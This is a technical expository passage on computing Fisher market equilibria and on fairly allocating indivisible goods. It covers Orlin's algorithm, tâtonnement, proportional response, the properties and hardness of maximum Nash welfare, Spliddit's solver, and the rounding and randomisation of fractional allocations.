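Raising prices until a set is tight does not by itself limit the number of steps, since MBB edges can appear, vanish and appear again. Devanur and colleagues obtained a polynomial bound by using balanced flows, which are maximum flows that spread the unspent money as evenly as possible. When good 1 is priced at $1.50, in one maximum flow agent 1 spends a dollar, agent 2 spends $0.50 and agent 3 spends nothing. The balanced flow leaves each of them with $0.50. Formally, a balanced flow minimises the sum of the squares of the unspent amounts, which is 0.75 here instead of 1.25.

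Mehlhorn gives a simplified algorithm that sorts the agents by unspent money and finds the first gap, where one agent has noticeably more left than the next. It raises the prices of the goods that the agents above the gap want until a new MBB edge appears or one of these agents has no money left. With n agents and n goods, each round shrinks the length of the vector of unspent amounts by a factor of at least 1 + c/n³, for some constant c. After on the order of n³ log(nU) rounds, where U is the largest value, so little money is left that the prices are almost exact. The equilibrium prices are fractions with denominators of at most (nU)ⁿ, so rounding each price to the nearest such fraction gives the exact answer.

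Orlin's *Improved Algorithms for Computing Fisher's Market Clearing Prices* (2010) gives a faster method that moves money in units of Δ. A good may temporarily take in up to Δ more than its price. When every agent has less than Δ unspent, the algorithm halves Δ and starts a new phase.

Let n now be the number of agents and goods together. A phase changes the amount that an agent spends on a good by at most nΔ, and this bound halves with each phase, so the changes from the current phase onward total at most 2nΔ. An agent who spends at least 3nΔ on a good at the start of a phase will therefore still be buying it at the equilibrium. Orlin calls the edge between them abundant. After each phase, the algorithm solves the linear equations that would hold if the agents bought only along the edges with large amounts of money. It stops if the solution is an equilibrium, so it can find the exact prices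 long before Δ reaches zero.

This version is only weakly polynomial. Orlin shows why with a single agent who has $1 and values two goods at 2ᴷ and 1. The second good's equilibrium price is 1/(2ᴷ + 1), so Δ must halve more than K times before the algorithm can detect that the agent buys it. K is roughly the number of binary digits in the larger value.

The strongly polynomial version skips the idle phases. The abundant edges divide the agents and goods into clusters. If the budgets and prices in every cluster nearly balance, many halvings of Δ may pass before another edge becomes abundant, so the algorithm calculates how far it can lower Δ in one jump and adjusts the prices to match. A new abundant edge then appears within O(log n) phases. Orlin breaks ties to keep these edges from forming a cycle, so there are at most n − 1 of them, and the whole run takes O(n log n) phases however large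 the values are.

### Running times

The table gives the bounds up to constant factors. U is the largest value, B the largest budget, ε the permitted error and L the length of the whole input in bits.

| Method | Number of steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid method | n⁸ log(1/ε) | approximate |
| Devanur and colleagues | n⁸ log U + n⁷ log B | exact |
| Mehlhorn's simplified algorithm | n⁷ log(nU) | exact |
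| Interior-point method | n⁴ log(1/ε) | approximate |
| Interior-point method with final rounding | n⁴ L | exact |
| Orlin, halving Δ | n⁴ log U + n³ log B | exact |
| Orlin, with jumps | n⁴ log n | exact |

The ellipsoid method, a general technique for convex programmes, repeatedly shrinks a region known to contain the optimum. *A Path to the Arrow-Debreu Competitive Market Equilibrium* (Ye, 2004) gives the bounds for an interior-point algorithm, which keeps every share of every good positive and moves towards the optimum by solving a system of linear equations at each step. Each step takes on the order of n³ operations, and about n steps reduce the error by a constant factor. To get an exact answer, the algorithm continues until it can tell which shares will end up at zero, then solves the remaining linear equations. Orlin's algorithm also ends by identifying the purchases and solving linear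 equations.

By these worst-case bounds, the first combinatorial algorithm was no faster than the ellipsoid method and slower than Ye's. Orlin's bound is the only one in the table that doesn't depend on the size of the numbers. Price raising also shows which groups of agents and goods determine each other's prices. The convex programme covers more kinds of preference than price raising does, including Leontief utilities.

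Price raising can also work where there is no convex programme for the equilibrium allocation. *Competitive Equilibrium in Labor Economies* (Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which users with budgets pay for tasks, and workers do just enough to reach an earnings target. An analogue of the Eisenberg-Gale programme describes its equilibria, but it is not convex, because tasks are chores for the workers. Raising the price of a task in short supply makes users spend less on it and workers earn more from it, so the shortage does not grow. With carefully chosen price increases, this procedure finds an exact equilibrium in polynomial time, and in strongly polynomial time if all budgets and targets are equal. After a change of variables, a linear programme also describes the equilibria of this market. Nobody knows whether such a linear programme exists for the ordinary linear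 Fisher market.

### Decentralised methods

The algorithms above need a central computer that knows every agent's values. Two simpler procedures need much less information, but they only approach the equilibrium.

The first method is the gradient descent on the dual that Cole and colleagues describe, in which each seller adjusts the price of one good. Economists call this kind of price adjustment tâtonnement, which Léon Walras proposed in the nineteenth century. The agents always spend their whole budgets on maximum bang-per-buck (MBB) goods, but demand doesn't match supply until the end.

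Suppose each price changes by half the difference between demand and supply, starting again from $1.50 for good 1. Agents 1, 2 and 3 can buy 3/1.50 = 2 units, but only one exists, so the price rises by $0.50 to $2. It then rises to $2.25, $2.42 and so on towards the equilibrium price of $3. The other prices stay the same if agent 4 divides her dollar in the right proportions. At $3.01, agents 2 and 3 would switch from good 1 to the cheaper goods, and demand for good 1 would drop from one unit to about a third of a unit. The dual objective has kinks at prices where agents switch goods, so a fixed step size can make prices jump back and forth across the equilibrium. Gradually shrinking the step size prevents this.

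The second procedure is proportional response, which grew out of work on peer-to-peer file sharing. Each agent divides her budget into bids on the goods. The price of a good is the sum of the bids on it, and each agent gets a share of it in proportion to her bid. In the next round she divides her budget in proportion to the value she got from each good:

new bid on good j = Bᵢ × vᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ / uᵢ

Each agent in the example starts by dividing her dollar equally among the goods she values. Good 1 then costs $1.95 and good 2 costs $0.70. Agent 2 gets a value of 5.27, of which 3.85 comes from good 1, so in the second round she bids $0.73 on good 1 and $0.27 on good 2. The price of good 1 rises to $2.40 in the second round and $2.60 in the third, and converges to $3.

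In each round of proportional response, agents spend their whole budgets and every good is sold, but until the procedure converges, some of the money goes to goods that are not MBB. An agent needs to know only her own values, her bids and the shares she received. The procedure is a form of gradient descent on Shmyrev's programme, whose variables are the bids. It reaches a rough approximation quickly, but other gradient methods can be much faster when high accuracy matters.

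### Utilities that put the equilibrium out of reach

The Eisenberg-Gale programme fails for many preferences with diminishing returns. A simple class is separable piecewise-linear concave (SPLC) utilities. An agent's value for a bundle is still the sum of her values for the goods, but her value for each good rises in straight segments that can get flatter as she receives more of it. For example, she might value bread at 10 per loaf for the first half loaf and 2 per loaf after that. Doubling her bundle may not double her utility, so the argument that she spends exactly her budget at the programme's optimum no longer holds.

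Vazirani and Yannakakis (2011) proved that finding an equilibrium for separable piecewise-linear concave (SPLC) utilities is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is among the hardest of them. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-hard problem would give one for every problem in the class, and most researchers expect that none exists. When the number of agents or the number of goods is fixed, however, polynomial-time algorithms can find exact SPLC equilibria.

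Approximate equilibria, which might be good enough in practice, are also hard to find. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding suitable prices is PPAD-complete even if demand for each good may differ from its supply by 9%, and the same holds for every constant error below 1/11. The proof builds markets that imitate logic circuits. Each variable becomes a good, and a high price stands for 1, a low price for 0 and a price in between for neither. Pairs of buyers act as the NOT and NAND gates. The result relies only on the usual assumption that PPAD problems have no general polynomial-time algorithm.

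*Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) raised the threshold to 1/9 and showed that finding an equilibrium stays hard with equal budgets, which guarantee envy-freeness. Its markets use only capped linear utilities, under which an agent's value for a good grows in proportion to her share up to a limit.

A fast method exists if agents will accept bundles that give them at least half of the best utility they can afford. It uses convex optimisation to find an allocation that maximises Nash welfare, then sets prices that clear the market exactly and give every agent at least that much. It is not known whether a fast algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the best affordable bundles. Deligkas and Hollender's team prove that no fast algorithm can always do so if the "PCP-for-PPAD" conjecture is true and PPAD problems are hard. The conjecture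 is that, for circuits whose gates compute with numbers, it is PPAD-hard to find values that approximately satisfy all but a small constant fraction of the gates.

Conversely, for a broad class of markets that includes the ones in their proof, showing that near-optimal bundles are PPAD-hard to find would prove the conjecture. Even without the conjecture, the problem is hard if the permitted loss of utility shrinks as the market grows, or if agents may not spend money on goods that are worthless to them.

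## Maximising Nash welfare over whole goods

The most direct way to adapt the Eisenberg-Gale programme to indivisible goods is to keep its objective and require every share xᵢⱼ to be 0 or 1. With equal budgets, the solution is the integral allocation with the largest product of values, called the maximum Nash welfare (MNW) allocation. The feasible allocations are now isolated points, so we can no longer set derivatives to zero or get prices from the KKT conditions, as we could for divisible goods. The maximiser is still fair and efficient.

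### Why the maximiser is EF1 and PO

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that, with additive values, every MNW allocation is EF1 and Pareto optimal. When the maximum product of values is positive, Pareto optimality follows for the same reason as with divisible goods.

The proof of EF1 shows that if an allocation is not EF1, moving one good raises the product of the agents' values. Suppose agent i envies agent j even after we remove any single good from j's bundle. Moving a good from j to i can raise or lower the product, depending on the good. For example, suppose i values her own bundle at 2, and j holds three goods that i values at 2 each and j values at 10, 1 and 1. The product is 2 × 12 = 24. Moving j's favourite good to i lowers it to 4 × 2 = 8, while moving either of the others raises it to 4 × 11 = 44.

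We therefore pick the good g* with the lowest ratio vⱼ(g)/vᵢ(g) among the goods in Aⱼ that agent i values, so that j loses the least value for each unit that i gains. We write uᵢ and uⱼ for the two agents' values for their own bundles.

1. The lowest ratio in a bundle cannot exceed the ratio of the totals, so vⱼ(g*)/vᵢ(g*) ≤ uⱼ/vᵢ(Aⱼ).
2. Agent i still envies j without g*, so uᵢ + vᵢ(g*) < vᵢ(Aⱼ).
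3. Multiplying these two inequalities gives (uᵢ + vᵢ(g*)) × vⱼ(g*)/vᵢ(g*) < uⱼ.
4. Rearranging gives (uᵢ + vᵢ(g*)) × (uⱼ − vⱼ(g*)) > uᵢuⱼ.

The left-hand side of the last line is the product of the two agents' values after the move. No other agent's value changes, so the original allocation did not maximise Nash welfare.

The optimum is envy-free when goods are divisible, because moving even a tiny slice of a good cannot raise the sum of logarithms. Moving a whole good g changes agent i's value by all of vᵢ(g), so the guarantee weakens to envy-freeness up to one good.

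### When the best product is zero

Sometimes no allocation gives every agent something she values, for example when there are fewer goods than agents. Every allocation then has a product of zero, so even giving everything to a single agent maximises it. In this case, Caragiannis and colleagues first find a largest set of agents who can all get positive value at once, which is a standard matching problem with fast algorithms. They then maximise the product over those agents and give the others nothing.

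If we delete good 2 from the running example, agents 1 and 2 both want only good 1, so at most three agents can get positive value. The rule may choose agents 1, 3 and 4 or agents 2, 3 and 4. Either way, the agent who gets nothing envies only the holder of good 1, and removing good 1 from that holder's bundle eliminates the envy.

The allocation is always EF1. Suppose an agent with nothing envies agent j even after we set aside one good that j values. Then j's bundle contains another good that the first agent values. Moving that good to her would give her positive value and leave j with positive value too, which contradicts the choice of a largest set of agents with positive value.

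### Where the maximiser falls short

An MNW allocation need not be EFX. *The Cost of EFX* (2026) gives an example with three agents, one of whom takes the only good she values. Of the remaining three goods, agent 1 values good 1 at 5, good 2 at 1 and good 3 at 0, while agent 3 values them at 2, 0.1 and 1. The product of their values is largest when agent 1 gets goods 1 and 2 and agent 3 gets good 3, since moving good 2 to agent 3 would lower it from 6 × 1 to 5 × 1.1. But agent 3 would still envy agent 1 if good 2 were removed from agent 1's bundle, because she values good 1 at 2 and her own bundle at only 1.

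Nor does an MNW allocation have to be fractionally Pareto optimal. Suppose two agents have these values:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The only allocation that maximises Nash welfare gives good 1 to agent 1 and the other two goods to agent 2. Each agent values her share at 4, so the product is 16. If agent 1 could trade three quarters of good 1 for good 2, her value would stay at 1 + 3 = 4 and agent 2's would rise to 2.25 + 2 = 4.25.

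No prices can therefore support this allocation. Good 1 is an MBB good for agent 1 only if it costs at most 4/3 as much as good 2, but good 2 is an MBB good for agent 2 only if good 1 costs at least 3/2 as much. Giving agent 1 good 2 and agent 2 the rest is both EF1 and fPO, but the product is only 15. Barman and colleagues proved that an allocation with both properties always exists. Their price-based algorithm finds allocations that are EF1 and PO without maximising Nash welfare.

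The theorem also depends on additive values. Values are subadditive when a combined bundle is worth at most the sum of its parts, and Caragiannis and colleagues give instances with such values in which no allocation is both EF1 and PO.

### No other welfare function works

A welfarist rule chooses an allocation that maximises some function of the agents' values, such as their sum, minimum or product. *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (Suksompong, 2022) considers functions that add up a separate term for each agent, and proves that only the logarithm, which is equivalent to maximising the product, always gives EF1. *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) extends this result to all welfarist rules.

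This left open whether another rule might guarantee something weaker, such as keeping envy within two or ten goods. In October 2026, Celine and colleagues proved that, for any fixed k and any number of agents, MNW is the only welfarist rule that guarantees envy-freeness up to k goods (EFk), or even proportionality up to k goods (PROPk). They assume that the welfare function is continuous and strictly increasing when all values are positive, and they consider only instances in which everyone can get something she values.

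Suppose two agents divide 1,010 identical goods, each worth 1 to the first agent and 100 to the second. Maximising the sum of the square roots of their values gives the first agent 10 goods and the second 1,000. We would have to remove 990 goods from the second agent's bundle to end the first agent's envy, and this number grows in proportion to the total number of goods. MNW gives each agent 505.

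The general proof also uses identical goods. Take nL goods, and let agent i value each at xᵢ/L. PROPk requires the rule to give every agent at least L − k goods, so for very large L everyone gets nearly L goods and agent i's value is nearly xᵢ. The welfare function must therefore be at least as high at (x₁, …, xₙ) as at the values from any other division of the same goods. One such division raises x₁ by a small percentage and lowers x₂ by the same percentage. Repeating this step many times, with ever smaller percentages, multiplies x₁ by any chosen factor T and divides x₂ by T, and welfare never rises along the way. The reverse argument shows that it never falls either, so the function can depend only on the product of the values.

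Maximum harmonic welfare, which counts a value of u as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u, also guarantees EF1 when all values are whole numbers. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024), in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, use it to illustrate a drawback of MNW, which avoids leaving anyone with zero almost regardless of how much the others lose. In the four-agent version of their example, agent 1 values only good 1, at 4. Agents 2, 3 and 4 each value the good with their own number at 1, the good before it at 3 and the rest at 0. MNW gives each agent the good with her own number, for values of 4, 1, 1 and 1. Maximum harmonic welfare produces values of 4, 0, 3 and 4. Both allocations are EF1 and PO, and which is fairer depends on how much weight one puts on agent 2's loss of a single unit.

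### How hard the maximum is to find

Finding an MNW allocation is NP-hard even for two agents with identical values. The values of the two agents' bundles always add up to the same total, so their product is largest when the split is as even as possible. Finding that split would show whether a list of numbers can be divided into two parts with equal sums, which is an NP-hard problem.

*Maximizing Nash Social Welfare under Two-Sided Preferences* (2023) notes that, for any fixed number of agents, an algorithm can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. When the number of agents can grow, the problem is APX-hard, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below some constant greater than 1 unless P = NP. Lee (2015) proved this in *APX-Hardness of Maximizing Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items*, with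 a constant of about 1.00008.

Garg, Hoefer and Mehlhorn (2017), in *Approximating the Nash Social Welfare with Budget-Additive Valuations*, raised the constant to √(8/7), about 1.069. Their proof starts from systems of equations such as x + y + z = 1 modulo 2, where each variable is 0 or 1. It is NP-hard to tell whether nearly all the equations in such a system can be satisfied at once, or only slightly more than half.

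The reduction turns such a system into a division problem by creating two agents for each variable, one for "x = 0" and one for "x = 1", and a large good that only those two want. Giving the large good to the "x = 0" agent represents setting x to 1. Each equation adds 12 small goods, three for each of its four solutions, and each small good is worth 1 to the three agents who match that solution. If the chosen values satisfy the equation, the three matching agents have no large goods and can share all 12 small ones. Otherwise, three of the small goods are wanted only by agents with large goods, so agents without large goods can use only nine.

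Each variable appears in k equations. The agents without large goods get 4k each if nearly all the equations hold, and at most about 3.5k on average if only half do. They are half of all agents, so the Nash welfare differs by a factor of √(4/3.5) = √(8/7). Garg and colleagues proved the bound for agents whose values stop rising at a cap. The argument also works for ordinary additive values if the large goods are so valuable that adding small goods to them makes a negligible difference.

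In *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP*, Viswanathan (2026) obtained a hardness factor of (81/65)^(1/3), about 1.076, assuming the unique games conjecture. This conjecture concerns constraints on pairs of variables, where the value of one variable in a pair fixes the value of the other. It is that telling whether one can satisfy almost all of the constraints or almost none is NP-hard.

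This construction has enough large goods for two thirds of the agents, and four agents value each small good. In the favourable case, the remaining third of the agents can share all the small goods equally. In the unfavourable case, the large goods are spread as if at random, so a fraction (2/3)⁴ = 16/81 of the small goods are valued only by agents who hold large goods. The agents without large goods then share at most 65/81 of the small goods' value. Since they are a third of all the agents, the Nash welfare falls by a factor of at least the cube root of 81/65.

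The best known polynomial-time algorithm, from Viswanathan's *A Better-than-e^{1/e} Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare* (2026), has a ratio slightly below e^(1/e), about 1.445. The best ratio achievable in polynomial time therefore lies between about 1.07 and 1.44.

The problem can remain NP-hard even when agents' values are simple. Akrami, Chaudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare in 2-Value Instances*, studied agents who value every good at one of two whole numbers. If the numbers are 1 and 5, their algorithm finds the optimum in polynomial time, but with 3 and 5 the problem is NP-hard. Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav (2026), in *Easier, but Not Easy*, proved that the problem is also NP-hard when all agents rank the goods in the same order and value each good more than all lower-ranked goods combined.

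### Exact solutions on Spliddit

These results concern the worst case, and the instances submitted to fair-division websites are usually small. Spliddit's original method looked for an envy-free allocation, then a proportional one if none existed, and then one that gave everyone her maximin share. An agent's maximin share is the most she could guarantee herself by dividing the goods into n bundles and receiving the worst one. Among the allocations that met the strongest achievable standard, the method chose the one with the largest sum of values.

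In January 2016, a user who was dividing an inheritance with his brothers tried Spliddit's demo with three people and five goods, where each person put 200 points on each good. Spliddit gave one person three goods and the others one each. This met the maximin standard, because any division of five goods into three bundles leaves some bundle with at most one good. MNW gives two people two goods each and the third person one, since 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1. Spliddit switched to MNW in May 2016.

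Caragiannis and colleagues compute the optimum with a mixed-integer linear programme, in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. For each agent and good, a variable equal to 0 or 1 records whether the agent gets the good. The logarithm in the objective is not linear, but values on Spliddit are whole numbers up to 1,000, so the programme's version of the logarithm only has to be exact at those points.

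For each agent, the programme has a variable Wᵢ that represents the logarithm of her value. Wᵢ must lie on or below each of 500 straight lines, which join the points of the logarithm curve at 1 and 2, at 3 and 4, and so on up to 999 and 1,000. Because the curve is concave, no line falls below it at any of these whole numbers, and at least one line meets it at each. Maximising the sum of the Wᵢ therefore makes each Wᵢ exactly equal to the logarithm of the agent's value. A more obvious formulation, with a separate 0-or-1 variable for each agent and each possible value, did not finish within a minute even for five agents and 15 goods.

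With the 500 lines, the programme solved random instances with 50 agents and 150 goods in less than 30 seconds on a quad-core computer. It also solved each of the 1,281 instances that users had created on Spliddit, which had 2 to 10 agents and 3 to 93 goods, in under three seconds. One user had about 1,400 inherited goods to divide among ten siblings, and an instance of that size took roughly 15 seconds.

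The MNW allocation gave every agent her full maximin share in more than 95% of the Spliddit instances, and at least three quarters of it in the rest. In the worst case, it guarantees each of n agents only 2/(1 + √(4n − 3)) of her maximin share, which is half for three agents. EF1 and PO alone guarantee only 1/n.

A solver's answer must be extremely close to the optimum for the fairness proof to apply. If the three people receive three goods, one good and one good respectively, the Nash welfare is within a factor of 1.11 of the best, yet the allocation is not EF1. On Spliddit, if an allocation violates EF1, moving one good between two agents would raise the product of their values. That product is a whole number no larger than 1,000², so its logarithm would rise by at least about one millionth. Any allocation closer to the optimum than that is EF1, and a similar argument shows that it is PO,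 so a fixed numerical precision is enough regardless of the number of agents and goods.

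## Rounding the Eisenberg-Gale solution

Finding an MNW allocation is NP-hard, but the Eisenberg-Gale programme is easy to solve, and its solution can be rounded by giving each good to one of the agents who hold a share of it. For Nash welfare, however, the fractional solution fails both as a guide to a good integral allocation and as a useful upper bound. Approximation algorithms for many other problems use fractional solutions in both ways, the second because no integral solution can do better than the fractional optimum.

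### A bound that is far too high

A standard way to prove an approximation ratio of 2 is to show that the algorithm's allocation always has at least half the Nash welfare of the fractional optimum. This cannot work here because even the best integral allocation can have exponentially less Nash welfare than the fractional optimum, as Cole and Gkatzelis show.

Take n agents with identical values for m goods. The first m − 1 goods are worth 1 each, and the last is worth 2^m. Splitting everything equally gives each agent (2^m + m − 1)/n, so the fractional optimum is at least 2^m/n. If the goods stay whole, one agent gets the large good, and the others do best by sharing the small ones, which gives them at most (m − 1)/(n − 1) each on average. The best integral Nash welfare is therefore at most

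(2^m)^(1/n) × ((m − 1)/(n − 1))^((n−1)/n) ≤ 2^(m/n) × m.

The integrality gap is then at least 2^(m(n−1)/n)/(mn), which grows exponentially with m for any fixed number of agents above one.

With two agents and 11 goods, the large good is worth 2,048. The fractional optimum gives each agent 2,058/2 = 1,029, while the best integral allocation has a Nash welfare of √(2,048 × 10), or about 143. The ratio is 7.2, and with 21 goods it is about 162. Measured against the fractional optimum, even an algorithm that always found the best integral allocation would appear to be off by these factors.

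The equilibrium prices show where the gap comes from. If each agent has $1, the large good costs about $1.99 and the ten small goods together cost one cent. Each agent spends nearly all her money on half of the large good. If the large good can't be divided, one agent gets about $1.99 worth of goods and the other gets one cent's worth. Cole and Gkatzelis get a much tighter bound by capping the total spending on any one good.

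### Shares that hide what agents want

In the running example, the fractional optimum of 2.54 is only 1.8 times the best integral Nash welfare of 1.414, but rounding the fractional shares gives a Nash welfare of zero. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each hold a third of good 1 and nothing else, and agent 4 holds all the other goods. This is the only equilibrium allocation, because good 1 costs $3 and only these three agents are willing to buy it. Rounding gives good 1 to one of them and leaves the other two with nothing.

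Cole and Gkatzelis point out that agents 2 and 3 look identical in this solution, although agent 2 would like good 2 and agent 3 the three small goods. If agent 1 gets good 1, the shares do not help us decide what to give the other two.

Two of the three possible roundings also violate EF1:

- If agent 1 gets good 1, agent 3 has nothing and values agent 4's bundle at 3. Removing one small good leaves 2, so the envy remains.
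- If agent 2 gets good 1, agent 3 envies agent 4 in the same way.
- If agent 3 gets good 1, the allocation is EF1. Agent 2 has nothing, but the only good she wants in agent 4's bundle is good 2.

The prices are more informative than the shares here, because the best integral allocation gives each agent only MBB goods, including some that agents 2 and 3 didn't buy. But in some instances the MBB goods don't help either.

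### An instance where every rounding fails

Caragiannis and colleagues first looked for a way to round the market outcome. Since that outcome is envy-free, they hoped that some rounding would be envy-free up to one good. They found a counterexample with three agents and 31 goods, including ten each of types b, c and d. The last row gives the equilibrium price of a single good when each agent has $1.

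| | Good a | Type b | Type c | Type d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 20 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Agent 2 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Agent 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Price | $0.947 | $0.047 | $0.063 | $0.095 |

In equilibrium, agent 1 buys all the goods of type b, agent 2 all those of type c and agent 3 all those of type d. They split good a, with agent 1 getting 10/18 of it, agent 2 getting 7/18 and agent 3 getting 1/18. At these prices each agent's MBB goods are exactly the goods she buys, so there are no ties to exploit. Rounding can decide only who gets good a:

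- If agent 1 gets it, agent 2 values her own ten goods at 10 and agent 3's at 13.
- If agent 2 gets it, agent 1 values her own goods at 10 and agent 3's at 13.
- If agent 3 gets it, agent 1 values her own goods at 10 and agent 2's at 13.

The envious agent values each of the ten envied goods at 1.3, so removing one leaves 11.7 and removing two leaves 10.4. The envy ends only when three are removed.

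Yet an envy-free integral allocation exists. Agent 2 gets good a and one good of type c, agent 1 gets the other nine goods of type c and all of type b, and agent 3 gets all of type d. The agents value their own bundles at 21.7, 16 and 10. This is also the MNW allocation. No rounding can reach it, because it gives agent 1 nine goods of which she had no share in the market outcome. The fractional optimum is about 15.2 and this allocation has a Nash welfare of about 15.1, so a loose bound does not explain the failure.

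### Fractional Pareto optimality survives

Every rounding of the market outcome is fPO, because each agent still holds only MBB goods. The rounded allocation is also an equilibrium at the same prices if we set each agent's budget to the total price of her goods.

In the 31-good instance, the roundings are fPO but unfair. The MNW allocation is fair and PO but not fPO, because agent 1 could give her nine goods of type c to agent 2 for 60% of good a. Agent 2 would lose 0.6 × 15 = 9 and gain 9, while agent 1 would lose 11.7 and gain 12.

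An fPO allocation does not guarantee that the goods are spread evenly, since giving one agent everything is fPO if she values every good. Whether a rounding is also fair depends on how far the cost of each agent's bundle is from her original budget.

### Rounding along a forest

Barman and Krishnamurthy (2019), in *On the Proximity of Markets with Integral Equilibria*, bound this difference. They call a market pure if it has an equilibrium in which nobody shares a good. Deciding whether a given market is pure is NP-hard, but they prove that every market is close to a pure one. Starting from any equilibrium, their algorithm finds an integral allocation in which the cost of each agent's bundle differs from her budget by at most the price of the most expensive good. It runs in strongly polynomial time and leaves the prices unchanged.

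The algorithm uses the spending graph, which links an agent to a good whenever the agent spends money on that good. The graph may contain cycles, as when two agents each spend $0.50 on each of two $1 goods. We can remove this cycle by having agent 1 move her $0.50 from the second good to the first while agent 2 does the reverse, so that each owns one good. In a longer cycle, we alternately add and subtract the same amount of money along the links until one link reaches zero. Every agent still spends the same total on MBB goods and every good still receives its full price, so the outcome remains an equilibrium and everyone's value stays the same.

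Once no cycles remain, the graph is a forest, so its n agents and m goods are joined by at most n + m − 1 links. Each good has at least one buyer, which accounts for m links and leaves at most n − 1 for additional buyers. So at most n − 1 goods have more than one buyer, and only these need rounding.

The algorithm picks one agent in each tree as its root and works outwards:

1. Give every good with a single buyer to that buyer.
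2. Take a root agent and give her the shared goods next to her, one at a time, as long as the total price of her goods stays within her budget.
3. Give each shared good that she can't afford to one of its other buyers.
4. Remove this agent from the tree, which makes the other buyers of her shared goods the roots of smaller trees, and repeat.

An agent can exceed her budget only by receiving a good in step 3 before her own turn, and she receives at most one such good. She can end up below her budget only if she missed that good or couldn't afford a good further out. In either case, adding the missing good would bring the cost of her bundle to at least her budget.

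In the 31-good instance, suppose agent 1 is the root. Her ten goods of type b cost $0.47, and good a would bring her total to $1.42, so it goes to agent 2 or agent 3. If agent 2 gets it, the three bundles cost $0.47, $1.58 and $0.95. Each differs from $1 by at most $0.58, which is less than the price of good a.

With equal budgets of $1, these bounds imply that the allocation is PROP1. Let αᵢ be the value per dollar that agent i gets from her MBB goods. No good gives her more than αᵢ per dollar, and all the goods together cost $n, so she values them all at no more than nαᵢ. Her proportional share is therefore at most αᵢ. If her bundle costs less than $1, adding one MBB good that she had a share of in the market outcome would raise its cost to at least $1, and she would then value it at αᵢ or more.

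The same reasoning limits envy. Adding one good to agent i's bundle brings its cost to at least $1, and removing one good from agent k's brings its cost to at most $1. Agent i gets her best value per dollar from her enlarged bundle and no better from k's reduced one, so she doesn't prefer k's. This condition is called envy-freeness up to one good more and less (EF¹₁). EF1 implies both EF¹₁ and PROP1, but neither of these implies the other.

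Like PROP1, EF¹₁ can leave an agent with nothing when one good is worth much more than the rest. In the running example, good 1 costs $3, so any root agent must pass it to another of its buyers, and two agents get nothing.

The algorithm finds allocations that are both PROP1 and fPO in polynomial time. *Fair Public Decision Making* had asked whether this was possible with PO, which is weaker than fPO. The method of Barman and colleagues guarantees EF1 with fPO but takes pseudo-polynomial time. Barman and Krishnamurthy ran their algorithm on random markets with equal budgets and uniformly distributed values. The result was completely envy-free in about 96% of them, and the rounding took much less time than computing the equilibrium. Values drawn this way rarely produce a good like good 1, which several agents want far more than anything else, so the percentage is weak evidence about instances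 like the running example.

### Drawing lots

A one-third share of good 1 can also be read as a one-in-three chance of getting it. If the agents in the running example draw lots for good 1, and agent 4 gets everything else, their expected values are 1/3, 5, 5 and 5, as in the market. The lottery is therefore envy-free and fPO ex ante, or before the draw. It must also be judged ex post, or after the draw, by whether every allocation it can produce is fair and efficient.

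If a lottery is fPO ex ante, each possible outcome is fPO too. Otherwise, replacing an inefficient outcome with a better fractional allocation would raise someone's expected value without lowering anyone else's.

Fairness doesn't automatically carry over to the rounded allocation, because many lotteries give the same probabilities. *Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Few Agents* (Babaioff and Frosh, 2026) gives the example of two people and 101 identical goods. Tossing a coin for all the goods gives each person half of them in expectation, and so does giving each person 50 goods and tossing a coin for the last one.

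Eric Budish and colleagues found a general way to choose the better kind of lottery. In every outcome, for each agent and every k, the number of her k favourite goods that she gets must equal the sum of her shares of those goods, rounded up or down. Lotteries that satisfy all these constraints exist for any fractional allocation, and a strongly polynomial algorithm finds one.

Suppose two agents each have a half share of four goods, which they both value at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each agent's shares of the first two goods add up to 1, so each agent gets exactly one of them and, similarly, one of the last two. Each agent's value after the draw is between 4 and 6, compared with an expected value of 5. If a single coin toss decided who got all four goods, one agent would get a value of 10 and the other 0.

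Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020) tightened the analysis of this method in *Best of Both Worlds*. If an agent's value after the draw is below her expected value, adding some single good that she could have won but didn't would take her above it. If it is above, removing some single good that she won by chance would take her below it. The method therefore gives a lottery over PROP1 allocations when applied to any proportional fractional allocation. When it is applied to the Eisenberg-Gale optimum, the outcomes are also EF¹₁ and fPO.

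Before the draw, this second lottery satisfies a stronger property, group fairness. No group of agents could take the goods of any group of the same size and divide them so that some members gained and none lost. For groups of different sizes, the definition scales the values by the ratio of the sizes. Group fairness implies envy-freeness when both groups are single agents, proportionality when one agent is compared with all agents, and fPO when both groups contain all agents.

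Freeman and colleagues also prove that the method could not start from a very different fractional solution. If a rule is group fair and still chooses the corresponding allocation when we replace every agent and every good with k copies, it chooses only allocations that maximise Nash welfare over split goods.

### Keeping envy within one good after the draw

In the running example, the market lottery has three outcomes, and two of them violate EF1. A lottery that starts from EF1 allocations instead may treat agents unequally before the draw. If agents take turns picking goods in a random order, every outcome is EF1 and everyone gets at least her proportional share in expectation, but some agents may still prefer others' chances. Freeman and colleagues show this with an instance like the following:

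| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 11 | 10 |
| Agent 3 | 11 | 6 | 10 |

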